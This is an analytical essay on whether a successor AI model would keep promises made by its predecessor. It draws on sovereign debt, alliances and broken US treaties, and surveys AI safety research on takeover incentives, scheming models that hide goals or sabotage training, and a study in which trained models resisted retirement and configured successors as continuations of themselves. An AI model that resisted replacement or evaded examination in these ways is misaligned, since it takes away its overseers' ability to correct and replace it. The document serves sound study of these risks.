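The 3% is measured among governments that defaulted, so it is not the chance that a new regime repudiates. A successor that kept paying its predecessor's bonds, as South Africa's did, does not count as a case, which suggests that repudiation is rarer among all changes of government. It must be much more common among revolutionary governments, since revolutions account for three of the ten cases but most changes of government are not revolutions. The data also leave out loans from other governments and from a country's own citizens. For these reasons,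 97% is not a sound starting estimate for q, the chance that Model B keeps Model A's promise.

Creditors took an average haircut of about 60% when a default overlapped with a war, revolution or break-up of the country, compared with about 40% otherwise. Revolution on its own was associated with a haircut 18.8 percentage points larger. That difference shrank to 6.5 points after also accounting for the country's income and debts, the length of the default and several other factors, and the evidence for any difference became fairly weak.

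Neither number isolates the effect of revolutions. The larger one includes the effects of the poverty and war that often come with them. The smaller one may leave out too much, because it compares only defaults of the same length, and a revolution can hurt creditors by delaying a settlement. Each extra five years of default went with a haircut 12.5 points larger. The smaller estimate also comes from only 164 restructurings, because many of the older cases lack data.

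### Alliances after a change in the leaders' supporters

Model A's promise is more like an alliance than a loan, because the partner relies on what the other side will do rather than on a payment. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. They asked whether leaders were more likely to end an alliance early after a change in who supported them at home.

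Political scientists studying alliances distinguished a new leader from a new base of support. If one general hands power to another from the same faction, only the leader changes. If a workers' party replaces a landowners' party, the base of support changes too. They found that nondemocracies' alliances tended to end early when the groups supporting the government changed. They found no such effect in democracies, even though democracies replace their leaders more often.

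Later work by the same research group makes the finding more credible. The group's full dataset covers 2,412 leaders of 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) examines alliances, United Nations General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Policy changed more in all four areas when leaders had new supporters. Democracies were usually steadier, except on trade, where they changed course as nondemocracies did. The sanctions result also depends on excluding the United States, which Mattes, in *Book Talk* (2023), calls a very stable user of sanctions.

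Trade is an exception because voters can see who gains and loses from a tariff, so a new leader's supporters are more likely to demand a change. Few of them have strong views about United Nations votes. Institutions may therefore protect inherited commitments least well when keeping them visibly hurts the people now in charge.

Mattes gives two reasons why democracies tend to be steadier. First, leaders who need broad support must share some supporters with their predecessors. If two leaders each need 60% of the population, at least 20% must have backed both, whereas two leaders who each need only 5%, as in a narrow oligarchy, may share no supporters. Second, other people can obstruct a leader who wants to change course. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, for example, judges ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country stayed. Donald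 Trump often attacked NATO in his first term, but Congress voted heavily in its favour and the United States remained a member.

She also warns that these protections can weaken. In a very polarised country, the two parties may share few voters and may want to undo each other's work for its own sake. A democracy that is becoming less free may exclude some voters and weaken its courts.

Conditions can change as well as supporters. *Premature Alliance Termination*, a study of alliances between pairs of states formed from 1816 to 1989, finds that alliances become vulnerable when the conditions that led to them change. An alliance that is still formally in force may also fail when a partner has to fight. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) finds that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time. This figure is useful for judging promises that have become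 hard to keep, but it covers all leaders, including those who made the promise themselves.

No one has tested whether any of this applies to AI models, so the comparison is an inference. If a single company can change a model's goals by retraining it without anyone else's agreement, Model B's position is more like that of a new ruler in a nondemocracy. The developer could add something like democratic checks by requiring outside auditors to approve any change to how Model B handles Model A's promise. These checks would apply to the developer's decisions, so they would not help if Model B had acquired goals that neither the developer nor the auditors intended.

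### Few revolutions, and lenders who chose their borrowers

Full repudiation is so rare that a few related events account for much of the record. Only three of the ten total losses followed revolutions, those in Russia, China and Cuba. China's and Cuba's revolutionaries had the Soviet example to follow, and both soon had Soviet support. These cases may be better evidence about communist governments between 1917 and 1960 than about revolutions in general.

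The possible causes also often occur together, as they did in Russia in 1918, and there are too few cases to separate them statistically. Comparing the two German states, or China in 1912 and 1949, helps, but the cases in each pair differ in several ways. East and West Germany, for instance, had different economic systems and different creditors' armies stationed there.

Lenders also decide whom to lend to, which makes successors look more reliable than they are. Suppose 100 governments want loans, and 20 of them would have successors that repudiate. If lenders recognise 15 of the 20 in advance and turn them away, only five of the 85 borrowers end in repudiation. The recorded repudiation rate would be about 6%, compared with 20% among all the governments that wanted loans. Alliances have the same problem, because governments mostly make them with partners they expect to stay. In an interview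 reported in Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds explains that others will cooperate only if they believe the relationship will survive the next election or overthrow.

People making the first deals with AI models would have much less experience to guide them than nineteenth-century bankers had. The closest equivalent in the debt record is lending to a country that has never borrowed abroad. In the 28 such cases that Graf von Luckner and colleagues identify, the median haircut was 54%, compared with 36% for more experienced borrowers. Most of that difference disappears after adjusting for income, debt and the other factors, so lenders may have lost more to new borrowers because those countries were poorer or more heavily indebted, rather than because lenders misjudged them.

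## Whether a far more capable AI would lose anything by breaking an inherited deal

A far more capable Model B might need no human help at all, which has not been true of any past government. Even the governments in the debt record that could do without their foreign creditors needed help from somebody else.

Writers on AI disagree about whether such a model would still lose anything by taking the 100 units that Model A promised to leave to people. Some expect it to lose nothing, while others expect it to lose trade with people or the trust of other AIs. Both sides cite the treaties that the United States made with Native American nations and then broke.

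### The case that it would lose nothing

If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a hypothetical young AI that people could still shut down. The AI does not care what people want, but it offers them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares advise refusing because they expect the AI to break its word.

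The two authors do not expect a superintelligence to have anything like human honour. People often keep promises even when they could safely cheat, which the pair explain by evolution. The benefits of a good reputation arrive late, so a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a precise sense of when cheating is worthwhile. The authors think AI training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Developers could train a model to keep deals, and the authors accept that weaker models may keep them. But they expect the trained preference to turn into something strange and unhelpful in a superintelligence, much as appetites that evolved for survival now lead people to eat ice cream.

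Nor would the AI have a practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking it.

An AI that could bind itself would still have trouble proving that it could. The paper compares its position to that of an honest used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so the buyer should pay only if at least 80% of the cars offered work. If most salesmen can tell when a buyer knows nothing about cars and offer that buyer broken ones, the share will be much lower, and even the honest salesman will lose the sale.

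There is a way around this in theory. In 2014, MIRI published work on programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots always cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. If people could read an AI this well, and released only AIs that would keep their promises, an AI that wanted to be released would have a reason to be that kind of AI. But people would have to predict what the AI will decide once it has become a superintelligence, and nobody can do that today.

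The argument about honour is the weakest of these. Training may not reproduce human honour exactly, but a model could have a different and weaker tendency to keep promises, which might be enough when keeping a promise requires little sacrifice. The argument about proof is stronger, though it applies a little less to Model B than to an AI that develops after its release, because people can examine Model B before they let it replace Model A. But a model that hides its goals might pass the examination.

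### Many small trades in place of one large promise

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also assumes that AIs will have goals that people do not share. It models a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets only 1,000.

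A contract not to attack would not help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. "AI Rights for Human Safety" instead proposes ordinary commerce, with AIs given the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals, and a court could enforce a deal of that size.

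In the model, each trade earns each side only 3, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation values distant gains the same as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just require more trades, but this holds only if trades are frequent or the parties are patient. At the yearly discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, one trade a day forever is worth about 21,000, well above 5,000. One trade a week forever is worth only about 3,000, so no number of weekly trades would make peace the better choice.

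The proposal also gives an AI savings to lose, so fines can deter it, whereas they can't deter a model that already expects its owner to delete it. By extension, if human courts controlled the accounts holding Model B's savings, they could confiscate the money when Model B broke Model A's promise. This penalty would work even if Model B had stopped trading with people, but only while it could not take control of the accounts.

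### How long people would have something to sell

Trade can protect people in the long run only if AIs continue to benefit from it. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, even after AIs are better than people at every task. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. That time is worth $500, so she does better to pay an accountant $300 to do them in an hour. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could spend its own effort on mathematics.

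The example depends on the lawyer's time being scarce. An AI can copy itself, so it may be able to do both jobs, at least until it runs short of chips or power. Even if it still hires people, their pay may not be enough to live on. Salib accepted this when he spoke to Daniel Filan in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP. Filan added that an AI might find it too much trouble to explain a job to someone who thinks far more slowly.

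Salib also told Filan that the model does not cover an AI with nothing to fear from people. It applies only if both sides believe useful trade could continue indefinitely. If both can see that trade will soon stop being worthwhile, the side that would lose a later conflict has a reason to attack now.

Salib and Goldstein therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares less than they first seem to. They describe a period in which people and AIs can still hurt and help each other, and they hope to extend it. All four expect trouble if people have nothing left to offer.

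### The fear of being next

Assadi makes a more ambitious argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He argues that even if people did no useful work and lived entirely on the income from their land and shares, AIs that owned property themselves would have a reason not to seize those assets.

Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, illustrates this with Alaska. The property there that the federal government doesn't own is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it and easily win a war over it. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, so people would work and invest less, and the states that took the property would end up poorer.

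AIs of different abilities could reason in the same way. Assadi described three kinds of AI to Filan in episode 48 of AXRP, with A models the weakest, B models better and C models the best. If the B and C models take everything from people because people are no longer useful, the A models will notice that they too will one day be obsolete and have savings worth taking. The B models can expect the same later. Each generation protects the old because it expects to grow old itself, as in the chains of one-term governments described earlier.

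He gives three conditions for this to work.

- There must be many AIs. One that can do everything by itself has nobody to reassure, and he accepts that this would defeat the argument.
- Progress must be gradual, so that AIs spend years inside the human property system and accumulate wealth there.
- AIs must find it hard to act together. If they could coordinate perfectly, they could agree to rob people and nobody else.

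Assadi thinks the conditions are likely to hold. In his essay, last revised in January 2026, he puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software at 5–10%, because research would have to speed up without new chips and with only data that AIs could produce themselves. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be roughly 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. These are personal estimates, and the argument for them depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

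Assadi also differs from Salib and Goldstein on an AI's goals. They take the goals as given, while he thinks property rights would encourage companies to improve them. If an AI could keep its wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building an AI that chose to hand over some of those wages.

### What War Communism shows about seizing property

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalising industry without compensation, taking grain from the peasants and trying to eliminate private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin then retreated and allowed some private property and trade.

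The world war and the civil war had also disrupted production and trade, so the policy was only one cause of the collapse. Recovery began after Lenin changed the policy in 1921, which suggests that it had done serious damage, but the fighting was also ending by then.

A more important difference from the AI case is that the Bolsheviks took grain from the people who grew it. A peasant who expects soldiers to take his surplus will sow less next year, whether or not he cares about property rights in general. If people produce nothing, Model B can take their property without losing any of their output. Output would fall only if the seizure frightened other AIs into producing less, and War Communism is poor evidence of that because the Bolsheviks took from almost everyone.

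A better test of Assadi's theory would be a government that seized property from people who did no work and left all producers alone. The American treaties come closer to this, since the United States took land from nations whose labour it did not need and protected the property of its own white citizens.

### What the United States promised the Cherokees and the Lakota

Yudkowsky and Soares treat the broken treaties as an example of how the strong behave in the last round of a game, when the other side can no longer retaliate. Assadi replies that breaking them was a mistake even from a selfish point of view. Neither side argues its position in much detail, and Assadi told Filan that he is no expert on the period.

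In 1791, in the Treaty of Holston, the United States guaranteed the Cherokees all the land they had not given up, and promised them tools so that they could take up farming. It had good reason to be generous, because its army was tiny and Spain, which held Florida and Louisiana, could have armed the Cherokees and their neighbours. That November, an alliance of Native nations in the north-west destroyed much of the army.

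In 1802 the United States made Georgia a promise that conflicted with its earlier one to the Cherokees about the same land. Thomas Jefferson's government agreed to acquire the remaining Indian land in Georgia as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. In return, Georgia gave up its claims to what became Alabama and Mississippi.

By 1830 the Cherokees had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, but they no longer had a foreign power that might help them. Britain had stopped supporting native allies after the War of 1812, and Spain had given up Florida. Prospectors had found gold in Cherokee country. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in May 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson did nothing to make Georgia comply.

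The United States used a new treaty to take the Cherokees' land in the east, without ever declaring that the guarantee of 1791 did not bind it. In December 1835, its agents signed the treaty with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority from their government. The group gave up all of that land for $5 million and land in the west. The principal chief, John Ross, protested, but the Senate approved the treaty with one vote to spare. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to leave, and historians commonly estimate that about 4,000 died.

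The Lakota had a similar experience. In 1868, after they and their allies had fought the army for two years over a trail through their hunting grounds, the United States agreed to abandon its forts along the trail. It reserved the Black Hills for the Lakota's "absolute and undisturbed use" and agreed that any later sale would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men. An army expedition found gold there in 1874. In 1877 Congress took the hills, relying on an agreement that only about a tenth of the men had signed.

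In both cases, the United States made the promise when breaking it would have been dangerous, and broke it once the land was worth more and the danger had shrunk (in the repayment condition, D had risen and p and G had fallen). The government also preferred a doubtful agreement to open repudiation. Model B might likewise find a few people willing to release it from Model A's promise, so the promise should state who has the authority to grant a release.

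### Whether breaking the treaties cost the United States

Assadi contrasts Jackson with Jefferson, who wanted the Native nations to adopt more efficient farming and give up the land they no longer needed. He argues that Jackson's policy made other nations distrust American offers, which made later wars worse.

Removal was expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought against their removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost an estimated $30 million to $40 million, more than the federal government spent in all of 1835. But the war does not show that distrust had spread from one nation to another, because the Seminoles were defending their own homes and the war began before the army removed the Cherokees.

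The gains were also large. Jackson's removal policy opened about 25 million acres, much of it excellent cotton land, to white settlement and slavery. It is hard to say whether a patient government could have bought the same land for less.

There is little sign that others refused to deal with the United States afterwards. It ratified about 370 treaties with native nations between 1778 and 1871, many of them after the Cherokee removal. Nations in the west may have signed with less trust, as Assadi suggests, but most had nobody else to bargain with.

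European lenders do not seem to have minded either. In January 1835, in the middle of the removals, Jackson's government finished paying off the national debt. The United States was one of the world's most reliable debtors while it was breaking its word to the Cherokees. Lenders could see that it treated the two groups differently, so they had no reason to think that a government that took Cherokee land would refuse to pay its bonds.

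In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Lakota of $17.1 million for the Black Hills, plus interest since 1877, for a total of more than $100 million. The Lakota have refused the money because they want the land. A penalty that came 103 years later could hardly have influenced Congress in 1877. At an annual discount factor of 0.95, a loss of 100 units 103 years from now is equivalent to a loss of about half a unit today.

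On balance, this history supports Yudkowsky and Soares on who punishes a broken deal, since the people losing their land did most of the punishing and third parties did very little. Assadi is right that the outcome was not inevitable, since the House and Senate votes were very close. But Jefferson's policy is not a reassuring alternative. In a private 1803 letter, he hoped that native leaders would run up debts at government trading posts and sell land to pay them. Assadi himself calls the sales "semi-coerced" and suggests that nations that adopted modern farming might have needed only a tenth of their land. If Model B followed that policy, people would keep perhaps 10 of their 100 units.

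### A gain that shrinks every year

In the earlier examples, Model B's yearly gain from dealing with people (G) stayed constant. Suppose instead that it shrinks by a fraction s each year as Model B learns to do without them. The value at risk is then pdG/(1 − d(1 − s)). The table shows this value when Model B will gain 8 units next year, refusal is certain to end its dealings with people, and d is 0.95. Model B would still give up 100 units by keeping the promise.

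| Yearly fall in the gain | Value at risk | Model B's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | Honour |
| 2% | 110 | Honour |
| 5% | 78 | Renounce |
| 10% | 52 | Renounce |
| 50% | 14 | Renounce |

Model B does better by breaking the promise if it expects its gain from people to shrink by more than about 2.7% a year. At 5% a year, it does better by breaking the promise now, while it still gains 8 units a year from them. People who watched only how much Model B currently depended on them would therefore get no warning.

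People could try other ways to ensure that a more capable AI has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein mention an extreme one, a system that would automatically destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. This would reduce what an AI could gain from an attack, but an accident could be catastrophic, and Model B would have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking.

Keeping the promise may also become a smaller sacrifice. If Model B becomes vastly richer, 100 units will be a tiny part of what it owns. This makes no difference if it values every unit equally, as an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would. But if its wants are limited, losing 100 units might eventually matter no more to it than losing 1 unit does now. A steady gain of about 0.05 units a year would then be enough to make it keep the promise.

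Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not give up even a small quantity of resources to keep its word. They are right if it has no reason to keep its word. But when the sacrifice is very small, a weak reason is enough, such as a slight liking for kept promises left over from training, or a 1% chance of losing 200 units of resources by breaking one. People can improve their chances by asking for promises that a successor with abundant resources could keep by giving up very little.

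### Other AIs in the place of creditors

If people can no longer punish Model B, other AIs might do it for them. Suppose Model B gains nothing from people and 40 units a year from trade with other AIs, and that this trade is worth 760 units to it. It should keep its promise if breaking it has at least a 13% chance of ending the trade. Other AIs could therefore protect people quite well even if they were unlikely to react to a broken promise.

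The United States' bondholders show why the chance might be close to zero. On a companion page, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one AI would not consider another a thief for taking from people, just as nobody considers a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds, and then they would not need to guess how Model B would treat them from how it treats people.

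Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the AIs that run on them, and if two AIs jointly built a third to enforce their agreements, one might hide a back door in it. As long as AIs have to predict each other's behavior from past conduct, a broken promise to people is at least some evidence of how an AI will treat other AIs. He also points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although it is far more sophisticated than he is. But police and courts protect the ice-cream seller whether or not other companies fear Amazon.

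Filan tested the argument on a harder case, in which the best AIs do 60% of all work, weaker AIs do the other 40%, and people do none. The best AIs never expect to become obsolete, so they don't fear being robbed next. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs would fear it, and that they might strike or demand higher wages if the best AIs robbed people. Filan objected that the best AIs could take the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first if threatened, and that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple work.

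Having many AIs also raises the risk that at least one will seize human property. Filan supposed that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that a first seizure would make others more likely. If 100 such AIs act independently, the chance that at least one seizes property is about 39%. Assadi thinks the other AIs might police the one that does. The United States was similarly responsible for policing settlers who moved onto Cherokee land, but it failed to do so.

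Assadi's argument about property does not address inherited promises. An AI that owns things has a reason to oppose theft. But an AI that replaces another may inherit promises it would rather not keep, so it has a reason to welcome a rule that successors are not bound by their predecessors' promises. Other AIs might therefore defend land that people already own and still see nothing wrong with Model B ignoring what Model A promised. If Assadi is right, Model A would protect people better by transferring the 100 units to them at once, in their own names, than by promising that Model B would leave them alone.

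### Evidence that would change each side's mind

Yudkowsky and Soares say the evidence that would matter most to them is a reliable way to look at a young AI and work out how the mature one will decide. Researchers could start with small promises, predicting from a model's internal workings which ones its successor will break, then training the successor and checking. If this worked, Yudkowsky and Soares would reasonably ask whether the method still worked on a model clever enough to fool it.

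Assadi's case would become much weaker if one AI system pulled far ahead of all the others. The main indicator of this risk is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort behind it doubles. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth that Assadi discusses, progress accelerates on its own if this number is above one and slows down if it is below one. Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that it has recently been above one, but calls the estimates extremely noisy. He gives a lower probability to an explosion in AI progress because he assumes that limited chips and data would hold it back, so evidence that AIs could improve quickly without more of either should change his mind.

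For Salib and Goldstein, the best evidence would come from jobs that AIs already do better than people. Trade might protect people for a long time if AIs with their own budgets kept hiring people for some of that work at a living wage, but it would not if the AIs stopped hiring as soon as they could run another copy of themselves.

Researchers could also test whether AIs punish on behalf of people. They could let a group of models trade with each other and with human participants over many rounds, and have one model break a promise to a person. In a second set of trials, it would break the same promise to another model. If its AI partners stopped trading with it only when the victim was a model, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If they stopped in both cases, that would support Assadi, though only modestly, because today's models have learned from human writing and might punish a cheat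 out of habit. The researchers could check this by making the other models give up large gains from trade in order to punish, and seeing whether they still did it when they had no reason to fear being cheated themselves.

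## Whether a new AI model is the same party as the one that made the deal

Whether other AIs would punish Model B for breaking Model A's promise depends partly on whether they regard the two models as the same party. Everyone agreed that Costa Rica remained the same state after Tinoco fell. There is no such agreement about whether a new AI model is the same party as its predecessor, and the answer may depend on how the developer made the new model.

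### Three kinds of successor

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a base model on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and do useful work. A successor to Model A could come about in three ways.

- The developer trains Model A's own weights further and releases the result as Model B.
- The developer goes back to the base model behind Model A and trains it differently. Models A and B are then siblings, and Model B never was Model A.
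- Another developer trains Model B from scratch, and people switch to it.

No treaty covers the succession of models, so matching these cases to states is an inference. Further training most resembles a change of government. Much of what Model A knew remains, like a country's land and people, while the goals guiding the model may change. But nothing limits how much the developer changes. A short update might alter only Model A's tone, while a long one might replace most of its goals.

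A sibling model, trained from the same base as Model A, fits neither category well. Ukraine and Russia both came out of the Soviet Union, but Ukraine does not owe what Russia has borrowed since 1991. Model B is in a similar position, because Model A made its promise after branching off from the base model. But Model B takes over Model A's work and computers, whereas Ukraine never took over Russia's. The comparison with Costa Rica is also weak. Costa Rica went back to its 1871 constitution, but its people had still lived through the Tinoco years, while a model that starts again from the base retains nothing of Model A's time in service unless the developer puts it there.

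Another developer's model is closest to a new state, which on the clean-slate view owes only what it accepts. The connection may be even weaker, because a new state replaces the old one on the same land, whereas a rival's model can run alongside Model A and take the 100 units while Model A is still keeping its promise. A promise from one line of models therefore protects against only part of the danger.

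People can also bring back an earlier AI model, which has no parallel among states. Redwood Research's proposal involves storing the early AI's weights so that later investigators can judge its conduct. A company that had stored Model A could restart it years later and ask it what the parties had meant by a disputed term, though Model A could not make Model B comply.

### What a model counts as itself

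In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) show that a little training can change what a model treats as itself. They used five openly available models and five definitions of "I", and trained a separate version of each model on each definition with 1,200 short dialogues. Each definition specifies what would count as the same individual, so it also implies whether each of the three kinds of successor would count. The table applies the definitions to Model B.

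| What "I" refers to | Model A's weights, trained further | Same base, trained differently | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | Different | Different | Different |
| One running process and its conversation | Different | Different | Different |
| The model family and its successors | Same | Same, if it belongs to the series | Different |
| The goal, or the preferences | Same only if these match | Same only if these match | Same only if these match |

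On the last definition, a rival's model could be the same party as Model A while a retrained Model A was not.

Before this training, the models said an identical copy was them in fewer than 1% of responses. Afterwards, the figure was 70% for models that identified with their weights and 83% for those that identified with their preferences, but 0% for those that identified with one running process. The models only chose between options in imagined situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version once, so the effect might not last or carry over to real decisions.

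Model B's own view of its identity seems like a poor basis for deciding what it owes. Serbia and Montenegro could not become the same state as the old Yugoslavia just by claiming to be, because other states had to agree. Similarly, people would do better to decide which models count as Model A's successors before they pay.

The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. If he is right, the AI party to a deal might disappear when the person closes the conversation, months before anyone replaces Model A. It might also survive the replacement if Model B took over the same conversation with its memory intact.

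### Promises made at the age of four

Yudkowsky and Soares think a smarter version of an AI is a different person from the weaker version, even when one grew out of the other. If Anyone Builds It describes a weak AI's honourable way of talking as a "mask". They expect the mask to lose control of the AI as it becomes more capable, so a sincere promise by the weak AI need not bind the smart one.

They compare this with promises people made at age four, which most adults do not feel obliged to keep. They warn against taking the comparison too far, but think it holds in one respect. The adult decides whether the promise still counts, and has much more context and clearer reasoning than the child had.

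On the continuity view, becoming wiser does not cancel a debt. A woman who borrowed money at 30 still owes it at 50, however foolish the loan now looks, and a country that replaces a reckless king with a careful parliament still owes his lenders. A four-year-old's promise isn't binding either, but that is because the child did not understand what promising involved. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives much the same reason for barring children from debt and long employment contracts. The comparison with children therefore better supports a rule about who is competent to make a deal than a claim about whether the later model is the same party.

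Under a competence rule, Model A's promise would count if Model A understood the terms. A model that can run a company's software engineering, like CoCo-Q in Redwood Research's story, probably understands a contract far better than a child does. The promise would still count if Model B were more intelligent, just as a lender keeps his claim when the borrower's heir is smarter than the borrower. Even if Model A was not competent, Model B could not necessarily cancel the deal and keep what it had gained. In many legal systems, people can cancel contracts they made as minors, but they may lose that right if they keep enjoying the benefits as adults.

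The argument is stronger as a prediction. An adult who feels no obligation probably won't pay, whatever the law requires. A more capable Model B would also be better at finding reasons the promise did not apply to it.

### What passes from one model to the next

Model B may inherit some of Model A's tendencies without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that a model can pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

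Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different weights. If transfer required the same starting weights, Model A's traits could pass to models built from it or from the same starting weights, but not to another developer's model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that it is not strictly necessary. The researchers worked mostly with very small models and compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and by how much the median student in that group exceeded its own control.

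| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

With number data, a shared origin makes a large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger models from two families, OLMo and Qwen. After learning from an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs, the Qwen student named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings, which gave them more chances to find a weak effect. Also, their strongest transfer between different models in the Pythia family, which they used most, often came after so much training that the student's general language ability got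 worse.

Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. A preference for bears transferred this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer was hardly subliminal, because the training data included the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In one variant, removing those names eliminated almost all the transfer from a small model to a larger one.

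A liking for bears is very different from a promise, so these experiments suggest at most that a general readiness to keep deals could pass from Model A to Model B through training data, more easily if the two share a base model. The transfer may also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models at first pick up a group of similar traits together, and that the effects become more distinct as training continues.

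If Model A was a schemer, the developer would not want Model B to inherit its other traits. Redwood Research suggests changing the training data between generations so that successive misaligned models are less likely to share goals. Doing so could also remove whatever inclined Model A to keep its word.

### Whether models keep promises they did not make

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model keeps a promise made by an earlier model. The closest is *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which studies promises made in office chat. In a typical episode, an AI assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once her meeting's agenda is final. Other messages follow, and in most versions somebody tries to cancel the booking.

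The researchers wrote the promise and placed it in the record as the assistant's own words. Each of the six models therefore had to act on a promise it had not written, although it had no way of knowing this. That makes the study slightly more relevant to successor models than it first appears.

When the models had no instructions about who could cancel a promise, they dropped uncancelled promises in 8% to 64% of runs, depending on the model. One task with missing information caused some of these failures. When Alice cancelled, the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B acknowledged the message but still booked the room in 69% of runs. The more capable gpt-6.1-sol did not make that mistake, but in 83% of runs it dropped the promise because a colleague with no authority told it to.

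A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised gpt-6.1-sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Without a clear policy, Model B might mistakenly accept a release from the wrong person. When the assistant kept its own list of promises, four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled ones.

These were mostly failures of memory and authority, since none of the models gained anything by breaking a promise. They are weak evidence about how a Model B that wants the 100 units for itself would act. In a better test, one model would make a promise in exchange for something, each of the three kinds of successor would receive the record, and the successors would have to give up more and more to keep the promise.

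Model A might also promise something without considering whether it will still be running when the promise is due. *Empty Commitments* (2026) found that in 45.9% of responses, small open-weight models made promises they could not keep, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol judged its own replies, so its figure may be too low. If the difference is real, a more capable Model A might be more willing to admit that it cannot promise what Model B will do.

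### Training the successor on the deal

The biggest difference from state succession is that developers make the successor. The tsar's ministers could not make Lenin want to repay their loans, but a developer can train Model B on documents about the deal, reward it for keeping similar promises and test it thousands of times before giving it any power. A state can write its debts into a constitution, but later rulers may change or ignore it.

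Even so, people may not be able to trust Model B far more than lenders could trust a revolutionary government. People bargain with a model like Model A because its training may have failed to give it the goals its developers intended. Developers who cannot reliably train a model to care about people may not be able to train one to care about a promise to people. If they can do so reliably, they could train Model B to leave the 100 units alone without a deal.

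Suppose training has a 60% chance of making Model B leave the units alone, whether the developer teaches it to respect the promise or the resource. People can then expect 60 units with or without the deal. The deal helps only if it improves those odds, for example because Model A agrees to stop sabotaging Model B's training data. If that raised the chance to 80%, the deal would be worth 20 units to people. That gain would come entirely from what Model A did before its replacement, not from its promise about Model B.

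Training may also have side effects. A developer who wanted Model B to treat Model A's promises as its own might train it to identify with the whole model family. Hao and Ho trained models to do this with dialogues from which they had removed every preference, intention and value judgement, but the models' choices still changed. The trained models rejected a proposal to retire their series 27 percentage points more often than before. When asked to configure a more capable successor for an operator, models without this training made the successor follow the operator in 96% of responses. The trained models did so in only 43%, and in 48% they made the successor a continuation of themselves.

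Model B might therefore become more likely to keep Model A's promises and, for the same reason, harder to replace. That could be a bad trade, because the power to replace a model is one of the few kinds of leverage people have.

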